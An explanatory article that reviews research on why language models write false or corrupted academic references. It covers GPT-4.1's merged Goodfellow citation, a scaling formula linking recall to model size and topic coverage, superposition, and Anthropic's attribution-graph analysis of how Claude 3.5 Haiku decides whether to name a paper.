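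The request may also have caused many of the wrong years. It was for recent papers, and its template used 2023 as the sample year. All four false records for highly cited papers are dated 2023, while the real papers date from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The template also placed the year directly after the authors, so GPT-4.1 had to write the year before the title.

A wrong year can then produce a wrong volume. One of the four records cites volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. That volume is from 2023, while the 2020 volume is 63. Another cites volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings, which is also from 2023, while the 2020 volume is 33. Because the volume matches the false year in both records, scoring the two fields separately may count one mistake twice and make volumes look harder to recall than they are.

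Other studies don't find years unusually difficult. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that nine open models got years right about as often as titles, and got author lists right far less often. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the year was correct in 98.7% of entries for popular papers, although those models could look it up. The evidence that models learn titles early and page numbers late is reasonably good, but Niimi's claim that years remain "essentially unlearned" needs a test with a different template.

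### When famous papers merge

Too little repetition can't explain every error. The most-cited of the four false records is about generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two neural networks against each other. Ian Goodfellow and seven co-authors introduced the method in 2014 and published a second article about it in 2020.

| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | The 2014 paper | The 2020 article |
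|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Goodfellow and six of the co-authors | Goodfellow and seven co-authors | The same eight |
| Title | "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" | "Generative adversarial nets" | "Generative adversarial networks" |
| Venue | Communications of the ACM | NeurIPS | Communications of the ACM |
| Year | 2023 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Volume and pages | 66(2), 84–96 | Volume 27 | 63(11), 139–144 |

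The start of the title comes from the 2014 paper and the venue from the 2020 article. Niimi suggests that the subtitle imitates the many surveys on the subject. It is also close to the title of a well-known 2013 article, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", which Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, two of Goodfellow's co-authors, wrote with Pascal Vincent. This is a closer match than the surveys. If GPT-4.1 took the subtitle from that article, it combined three works with overlapping authors.

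Niimi calls this memory interference. The 2020 article has 19,612 citations, far above the upper threshold, but the 2014 paper is also famous and has nearly the same title and authors. More repetition wouldn't necessarily help, because the 2014 paper's details are also repeated often.

The record is also hard to classify. Niimi matched it to the 2020 article and scored it as a real paper with false details. But nobody wrote a paper with this title, so it could equally be a hybrid. Borderline cases like this may explain why the number of records that matched real papers is 81 in the 2025 report and 83 in the later analysis.

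### The comparison with Hopfield networks

To explain the merging, Niimi turns to a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. A Hopfield network consists of units that can each be in one of two states, +1 or −1, and the strengths of the connections between them store a set of patterns. Each arrangement of the units has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. The network flips one unit at a time whenever this lowers E, and stops when no flip will lower it. The connection strengths put the stored patterns at low points of the energy, called attractors. If the network starts with a damaged copy of a pattern, it usually ends at the complete one.

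However, if two stored patterns are very similar, their low points can merge. The network then settles on a blend that matches neither pattern, called a spurious attractor. In Niimi's comparison, each well-memorised reference is an attractor, and the Goodfellow record is a blend of neighbouring references.

The connection with language models comes from work that Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, has the same mathematical form as retrieval in a modern type of Hopfield network. Retrieval of this kind gives every stored pattern a weight according to how well it fits the query, and returns the weighted average:

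weight of pattern i = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the fit of pattern i. Suppose that three patterns have fits of 5, 5 and 0. Their weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the result is an almost even blend of the first two.

Niimi offers this as an analogy and does not claim to have demonstrated the mechanism. Attention retrieves information from tokens already in the text, such as the user's request and the part of the reference written so far, but whatever GPT-4.1 retained from training about Goodfellow's papers is in its parameters. Ramsauer's result does not establish that references stored there behave like attractors.

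Ordinary next-token prediction could also produce the Goodfellow record, much as in the RFM example, because it does not require the later fields to come from the same paper as the earlier ones. Under both accounts, we would expect more mixing among papers with similar titles and authors, so we could not tell which account is right by finding more examples. We would need to take measurements inside a model, and OpenAI does not allow outsiders to do this with GPT-4.1.

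### Newer models and other tests

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the proportions have since changed. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) applied the same scoring to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, again without search. Each model wrote ten references on each of 25 topics, once with little or no reasoning and once with more. Reasoning means working through intermediate steps before answering.

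| Model | Fully correct | Real paper, false details | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 49% | 39% | 12% |

Some of the improvement over GPT-4.1 may come from the request, which asked for "famous" journal articles, while the earlier one asked for recent papers. Niimi says famous papers are easier to recall, so we can't tell from the table how much the models improved.

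This follow-up also suggests that a false field does not always reveal a gap in memory. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the request for journal articles was hard to meet. Without much reasoning, the models often ignored the request and gave accurate references to conference papers. With more reasoning, the share of records that presented a conference paper as a journal article rose from 2.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10% for Gemini.

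One such record has the right title and authors for "Autoformer", a NeurIPS paper on forecasting, but places it in an IEEE journal with an invented page range. Niimi argues that the paper is so widely cited that the model should have memorised the real details. The template in the original experiment also labelled the venue slot "journal", which may have caused some of GPT-4.1's venue errors. One error places a famous NeurIPS paper on retrieval-augmented generation in a journal, but another places a journal article in NeurIPS, which the label can't explain.

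The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictable Confabulations* that the papers a small Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a much larger one.

The link between citations and recall can also be much weaker than 0.75. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models' combined scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with citation counts. These papers were recent and half had 24 citations or fewer, so they were less well known than those in Niimi's sample. The researchers also chose the papers themselves, whereas Niimi let GPT-4.1 choose, and a model is likely to name papers that are well represented in its training text. Questions about authors separated highly cited papers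 from the rest better than questions about titles, methods or venues did, which fits Niimi's finding that first authors are among the details a model learns early.

For the 134 papers from 2024, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.19, even though most had two citations or fewer when the models' training data ended. The models can't have learned these papers from citations that came later. Shen and colleagues suggest that early attention, such as online discussion, both puts a paper into the training text and brings it citations later. If so, a citation count partly measures how prominent a paper and its authors were from the start. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to train a model on text where they control how often each reference appears.

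## Thirty-eight models and 24 topics: when recall breaks down into mixtures

Niimi's main experiment used one model and popular subjects, so it can't show how much recall depends on model size or topic. Smith and colleagues varied both. They had 38 models write ten references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group, for instance, starts with "education" and ends with "school dropout prevention in rural areas".

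The models produced 8,913 references. A checking service called SourceVerify compared each one with real records, field by field, and gave it an authenticity score. Another language model scored its relevance to the topic. Smith and colleagues multiplied the two scores to get a measure they call quality, which runs from 0 to 1. An invented paper scores close to 0, as does a perfect reference to a paper on another subject.

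Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four authors tested the service against their own judgement on 288 references and left out Smith's ratings. SourceVerify never accepted a false reference as real, but it failed to confirm about one in nine real papers. Every reference it missed had at least one wrong detail, so the study probably counts some corrupted references as inventions.

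### Size and subject in one formula

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They come from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues averaged the scores for each model on each topic and fitted this formula to the 384 results:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

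P is the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues don't state the unit, but it has to be billions, because every model would score almost 1 if P were the full count. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, used as a proxy for the amount of training text about it. The function σ is the logistic curve that Niimi also used, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size term is 1.48 × log₁₀ 8 ≈ 1.34. OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change, so the topic term for that subject is 0.46 × log₁₀ 1,200,000 ≈ 2.80. Adding the two terms and subtracting 5.19 gives −1.05, and σ(−1.05) ≈ 0.26. The table gives the results for other sizes and for the narrowest topic.

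| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row lies outside the range of the fitted models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, offers a rough check. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, well below the prediction. However, it is a mixture-of-experts model rather than a dense one, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

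Model size matters far more in this formula than the number of works on the topic. Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 to the sum, the same as about 1,600 times as many works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure far exceeds the size of the largest model in the fit.

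The formula explains 60% of the variance in the scores. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the topic adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, for example, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Llama 3.1 70B also scored well above Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. The formula has no term for training data or methods. The 384 results are also not independent, because they come from only 16 models and 24 topics, and Smith and colleagues warn that this makes their error margins too narrow.

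The topic count is a crude measure too. It comes from a search of titles and abstracts, so the 8.6 million works on "energy" presumably include a lot of physics and chemistry. A broad topic also makes the task easier by giving the model more works to choose from. A model asked about climate change can list the ten papers it remembers best out of more than a million, but there are only 32 works on rural school dropout. Some of the apparent benefit of extra training text may come from this wider choice.

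### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

The psychiatric test of GPT-4o mentioned earlier, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, examined the effect of topic within a single field. In June 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one a general overview and the other on treatment through apps and websites. They chose depression as the most familiar disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, as the least familiar.

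| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Fully accurate, among references to real works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 29% |

GPT-4o fabricated far fewer references on depression than on the other two disorders, as the formula predicts. It fabricated references at almost the same rate for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, but made many more errors in its references to real papers on body dysmorphic disorder. So when a subject is unfamiliar, a model can get the details of real papers wrong as well as invent papers.

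Narrowing the subject had less consistent effects. GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the references in the specialised review of binge eating disorder and 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder the pattern was reversed, with 24% in the specialised review and 32% in the general one. Each percentage is based on only 17 to 36 references, and Linardon and colleagues ran each request once, so a second run could easily have changed the results.

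### More facts than directions

Smith and colleagues explain their formula with an idea called superposition. While a language model processes text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. This list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In the usual account, each concept or fact the model has learned corresponds to a direction in that space.

Directions at right angles don't interfere, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m of them. A model that has to store more than m facts must let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart also fit, but the overlap between any two (the cosine of the angle) is −0.5, so a reading along one picks up a good deal of the others.

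Spaces with many dimensions are more forgiving. The typical overlap between a large number of well-spread directions is about

overlap ≈ 1 / √m

With 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or less than 0.02. The model can store far more facts than it has dimensions, but each retrieval includes some background noise. Four times as many dimensions would halve the noise.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides the evidence that Smith and colleagues rely on. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress long lists of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the networks represented all the features in overlapping directions, the squared overlaps shrank in proportion to 1/m, and usually the errors did too. The squared overlaps followed roughly the same rule in four families of open language models with between about 100 million and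 70 billion parameters.

In the language models, Liu and colleagues measured the directions for tokens in the final layer, which converts the model's state into predictions of the next token. A bibliographic record is much more complicated to store than a token, and their small networks lacked the layers that do most of a language model's processing. Their results make it plausible that stored references interfere with each other in the same way, but they didn't test this.

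### From overlap to the formula

Smith and colleagues start from the premise that a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal, or how strongly training has stored it, is greater than the noise from all the other facts. A bigger model has less noise, and a fact that appears more often in the training text has a stronger signal. The researchers need several more steps to turn this into a formula.

| Step | In symbols | Basis |
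|---|---|---|
| Overlapping facts create noise | noise ≈ 1/√N, where N is the number of usable dimensions | Geometry, with support from Liu and colleagues |
| Larger models have more usable dimensions | N ∝ Pᵃ | Assumed |
| Repetition strengthens the signal | signal ∝ fᵇ, where f is how often the fact occurs in training | Assumed |
| Facts on well-covered topics occur more often | f ∝ Sᶜ | Assumed |
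| A few facts are very common and most are rare | f ∝ k⁻ᶻ for the k-th most common fact | Measured for the concepts in OpenAlex, assumed for facts |
| The score follows an S-shaped curve | quality = σ(…) | Chosen for convenience |

Combining the two steps about frequency, the k-th most common fact on a topic has a signal proportional to (Sᶜ k⁻ᶻ)ᵇ. The noise is proportional to P^(−a/2). The signal falls as k rises, and at some value of k it drops below the noise. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the number of facts the model can recall:

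k ∝ P^(a/2bz) × S^(c/z)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, with one term for log P and another for log S. The logistic curve then keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1.

The fit can't confirm the individual steps, because the exponents a, b, c and z appear only in combination, in the coefficients 1.48 and 0.46. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their account as inspired by superposition, not derived from it. Any other theory in which recall improves with the logarithms of size and frequency would fit the scores just as well. The topic count also has two effects in the derivation, since more papers on a subject mean more repetition of the well-known facts but more facts to store.

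Researchers began to dispute superposition in the autumn of 2026, mostly over whether it affects neurons, the individual units inside a network. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

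These results don't necessarily contradict Smith and colleagues. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the state that a model passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons within each layer. The final layer that Liu and colleagues measured takes that state as input. If Linsefors is right, the noise would arise as the model passes information between layers, and the formula could still hold with a somewhat different explanation.

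### Templates, damaged records and a plateau

The S-shaped curve has three parts, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. Models on the floor mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics, from malaria to mobile banking.

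On the ramp, models recall more real papers but often get some of the details wrong. The Llama models show the change.

| Size of Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two. It includes both references that SourceVerify matched to a real paper despite an error and references it passed on for a human to check. In the validation test, all the matched references were real, but most of those passed on were not. The column therefore contains both corrupted references and inventions. It gets smaller as the models grow but doesn't disappear, so a model doesn't switch directly from inventing papers to recalling them perfectly.

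Larger models also recall more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model and 589 for Hermes, a version of that larger model with additional training. Across ten models from the four families, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size.

The mix of topics may explain part of that fall. Each median combines a model's correct references on all 24 subjects, and larger models get more of them right on narrow subjects, where even the leading papers have few citations. That would still fit the idea that models lose rare material first, but the fall would be a weaker test of whether citations matter within a subject. Smith and colleagues also couldn't match about 10% of the papers to a citation count. Most of those papers were obscure, so the true medians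 are probably lower.

The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on quality, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the largest open models may still have room to improve. But the quality score includes relevance. On authenticity alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.89. The leading models lost many of their points by citing papers that didn't quite fit the topic, which is a poor measure of how well they recall references.

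The scatter around the curve doesn't show a clear ceiling either. For the 16 dense models, the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.11 in the lowest third of predictions to 0.18 in the middle third and 0.20 in the highest. If the models were levelling off near a perfect score, their results should bunch together at the top.

### Stored but out of reach

A model that writes a false reference may still have the correct one stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue. To test whether the model could retrieve the fact, they asked direct questions without the passage, in different wordings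 and in both directions.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but without reasoning they failed to retrieve 26% to 34%. Rarity affected retrieval much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It could directly retrieve 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

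This complicates the account of noise and signal but doesn't refute it. A fact whose signal is weaker than the noise is still stored, and a passage that leads up to the answer might strengthen the signal enough to make the fact retrievable. The two studies disagree more about the effect of model size. Smith and colleagues expect larger models to retrieve more because they have less noise. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model had not stored from 85% to 23%, while failures to retrieve stored facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

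References may be especially hard for a model to recall. Smith and colleagues asked for them in a style that puts the authors first, so a model has to get from the topic to a surname before it writes any of the title. If it starts with the wrong surname, the right title becomes less likely, even if the model could have completed the reference given the correct first author. This is an inference from how models generate text. Calderon and colleagues tested Wikipedia facts rather than references, and those facts probably appear much more often in training text than most academic papers do.

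Reasoning offers a partial test of whether false references are mainly failures of retrieval. In models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as stored but not directly retrievable, so it should also help with false references if they have this cause. Smith and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and the results were mixed.

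| Model | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Reasoning helped the smallest model a little and made the other two worse. These models are much smaller than the ones that had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts, and they may not have stored the references at all. The comparison is also imperfect because the reasoning versions generated text with some randomness and the others did not. But in Niimi's follow-up test of larger models, reasoning also raised the share of invented papers for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. So far, there is little evidence that longer reasoning reliably helps models recall the right reference.

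### A damaged memory or a common name?

When a false reference contains a real person's name, it is hard to tell whether the model was recalling something that person wrote or needed a surname and picked a likely one. Smith and colleagues favour the second explanation for models on the floor, where they think surnames such as "Smith" just fill a slot. Almost any field has a researcher called Smith, so a checker that looks for a matching author will often find one by chance.

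The Paolone reference from NeurIPS is at the other extreme, because its nine authors did publish a paper together. Suppose a model was only choosing names common in power systems research, and each of Paolone's eight co-authors independently had a one in ten chance of being chosen. The chance of getting all eight would be one in 100 million. Some record of the real paper must have influenced that reference, whether from a model's parameters or from a document the authors had supplied.

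Many hybrids fall between these two cases. The invented paper on novice programming mistakes credits Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who works in computing education. A model could have produced his name after learning only that it often appears near the subject, without recalling any particular paper. The name would change with the topic, so this is more than filling a slot, but it isn't faulty recall of a publication either.

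Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a middling score can come from a real paper with damaged details or from an accidental resemblance to an unrelated one, so the scores can't distinguish between the two. They add that this confusion is worst on the steep part of the curve, where one would also expect the most corrupted references. Their count of surnames is more informative. A name that appears under every topic is almost certainly a filler the model uses when it needs an author, whereas a name that appears only under the topics where it belongs must reflect something the model has learned.

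The multiple-choice test by Shen and colleagues offers some evidence that models do connect names with individual papers. The wrong answers to its author questions were other prominent authors from the same field, so knowing which names belong to the field wasn't enough to answer correctly. These questions also best separated highly cited papers from the rest, so at least some of the models had probably linked the titles of well-known papers to their authors.

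But recognising the author of a real paper is a different task from writing a name next to an invented title. For a reference like Luxton-Reilly's, the model could produce the same text by associating the person with the subject or by half-remembering a real paper. Telling these two explanations apart requires evidence about what the model computes as it writes the name.

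## Claude 3.5 Haiku and a paper its named author did not write

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, when it credited a real researcher with someone else's paper. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it, so the answer is a corrupted reference with two fields, a real title and a false author.

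Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, who is less well known than Karpathy. This time Haiku apologised and replied that it could not confidently name one. They wanted to know why the model declined for Batson but not for Karpathy.

### Features and graphs

In a language model, attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of neurons process it at each token. Neurons are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things, though researchers now dispute this. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neuron layers using 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by reading passages that activate it and looking for what the passages have in common.

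The researchers build a replacement model by putting the features in place of the neurons. They can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in a companion paper. Each node is an active feature, and each link shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another feature or a possible next token. They remove the nodes with little influence and group similar features by hand.

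The replacement model only approximates Haiku. Its graphs include "error" nodes for the activity it fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those nodes. It also copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

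### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

The researchers worked out the mechanism with questions about sport. Without the chat format, Haiku completed a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, so the model could only guess. When they asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and declined to answer, because Anthropic had trained it to avoid such guesses as an assistant. The graphs suggest that this works in four steps:

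1. The chat format itself activates a group of features labelled "can't answer", so the model declines by default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known answer" features. Both groups suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. Other features push towards an answer throughout. For Batkin they favour the name of some sport, but the refusal is stronger. For Jordan nothing holds them back, and Haiku writes "Basketball".

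None of these steps checks whether the model can retrieve the particular fact in the question. The model relies on familiarity with the name instead, which usually works because models that recognise a name tend to have learned basic facts about the person. Karpathy's field, deep learning, is much easier for a model to retrieve than the papers he wrote.

Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly, and none were active in the Batson prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model had no specific paper to name. Once the model was going to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess.

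### Turning the features up and down

To test this, they forced groups of features to multiples of their normal activity. A negative multiple pushes a group below zero.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | Starts to decline (99.7% probability) |
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess" becomes the likeliest answer (51%) |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" replace "Basketball" |
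| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" at +20× | Still "Basketball" (99%) |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" at +5× | Mentions several papers but declines to give a title |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" at +15× | Invents a work called "The Batson Principle" |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" strongly reduced | Declines to name a paper |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit. In the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features rose from 7% to 32% and then 57% as Lindsey and colleagues set the "known answer" group to −5× and then −10×. But making Jordan's name look unfamiliar did not produce a refusal. The researchers also needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

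In the activity levels printed with the experiments, the "known answer" group was at 28% when Haiku declined to answer about the invented Batkin, and at only 5% when it answered about Karpathy. If the two percentages are on the same scale, the overall strength of this group can't have determined whether Haiku answered. Features specific to Karpathy may have suppressed the refusal directly, as features specific to Jordan did. The account rests on four chat questions, two about sport and two about papers, which is too few to settle this.

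### Was the fact really missing?

Haiku probably had a correct answer stored. In one of the longer replies printed with the experiments, it first names the ImageNet paper, but then attributes that paper mainly to Krizhevsky and Hinton and gives "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" instead, which Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015) did write. Changing the "known answer" features could not have supplied that title, so it must have been in the model's parameters.

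The error therefore looks like the retrieval failures that Calderon and colleagues measured. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "confabulation" only for errors that persist however one runs the model, and "semantic illusion" for errors on facts the model can state correctly when asked again, in different words or even the same ones. The Karpathy answer seems closer to a semantic illusion.

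Karpathy and many others wrote "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", a 2015 article about the competition that made the Krizhevsky paper famous. Haiku may have confused the two works, which have similar titles and subjects, rather than simply guessed. GPT-4.1 seems to have merged Goodfellow's papers in much the same way. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this explanation for Haiku's answer.

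There is also some evidence that fame alone does not explain such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with competing scientists as possible answers. Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, falling from 34% to 17% in one Claude setting. Specific associations, such as a scientist's field, institution or award, seemed to mislead the models. Karpathy's link to deep learning may have mattered more than his fame, at least in the choice of title.

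### Known and unknown names in other models

Anthropic's account builds on earlier work with Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out names in between.

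They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. For every feature they calculated

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and looked for features that scored well on all four kinds of name. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. The best "unknown" feature in the smaller model responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while its "known" counterpart responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

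To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the model's internal state x:

new state = x + αd

With α set to about twice the length of x, the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The "known" direction made it invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, though it reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

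The "unknown" direction also weakened attention from later parts of the model to the name. The model needs this attention to extract facts about the person or thing named, so a feature of this kind may affect recall as well as the decision to answer. Ferrando and colleagues did not test authors or papers, so in these two studies only the Karpathy and Batson questions show how a model responds to a familiar or unfamiliar author's name.

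### Does a model use these features normally?

Adding a very large α could force a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, returned to the two Gemma features to check. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the "unknown" feature increases refusals. They then took the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown name and copied it into a matched question about a known one. Their measure of the effect is

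ρ = (rise in refusals after copying) / (normal difference in refusals between the two questions)

If a model declined 10% of questions about known names and 50% about unknown ones, and copying the value raised the 10% to 14%, ρ would be 4/40, or 0.1. A ρ of 1 would mean that the feature reproduces the whole difference. Che and Li found that copying natural values of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, so the method can find an effect where one exists.

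This weakens the claim that Gemma normally relies on those two features, though the information could be spread over many other features. Nobody has run this test on Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues worked with groups of features, but their changes of 5 to 20 times normal activity are open to the same objection.

Refusal may not be the default in other models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared its highest score for a token that starts an answer with its highest score for a token that starts a refusal:

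Δ = best answering score − best declining score

On average, the model leaned towards answering (Δ ≥ 0) for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the earlier layers shifted it towards answering, and parts of the later layers counteracted this shift, often too weakly. In Haiku the order seems to be reversed, with the refusal active from the start and familiarity suppressing it.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also describes made-up answers as the default. In two small models, a single direction in the late layers was enough to trigger a refusal, but no comparable feature stood out for making up an answer. The models apparently just produced an answer without the fact it required.

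These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the questions that Nguyen and colleagues used did not depend on recognising a name. The questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The default could also vary with how each developer trains its models to decline. Each study shows that a model can contain a usable signal that it should not answer, and still answer.

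### Where an invented title comes from

The known-name circuit could explain why a model falsely attributes papers to familiar authors, but not how it composes a title for a paper that nobody wrote. The ImageNet title is real. "The Batson Principle" comes closest to a hybrid reference in Anthropic's experiments, and Haiku produced it only after the researchers had raised the "known answer" features to 15 times their normal level. Haiku described the work as a discussion of ethics in business, so it may have had no particular Josh Batson in its memory. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace how it composed the title.

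The request was also unusual because it named an author. Niimi, like Smith and colleagues, gave models a topic and let them supply the authors, so the question contained no author's name that could suppress a refusal. A familiar topic might also suppress one, since the "known answer" features respond to topics as well as people, but none of the published examples tests this with a request for references.

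Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues does show how Haiku can produce one field of a reference, the year. They gave Haiku an unfinished reference to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and it completed the year as 1995 with 98.6% probability. The graph included features for journals founded around 1960 and a feature that Haiku also uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. Haiku was apparently adding the volume number to the year before the journal began (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the most likely year became 1998.

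A model that calculates a year this way does not need to remember the article. The same arithmetic would explain why GPT-4.1 paired the false year 2023 with volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*, which began in 1958 (1957 + 66 = 2023). Niimi's template put the year before the volume, so GPT-4.1 would have had to subtract 1957 from the year to get the volume, and nobody has checked whether it did. But if models calculate some fields, the year and volume of an invented paper can match the journal's real numbering.

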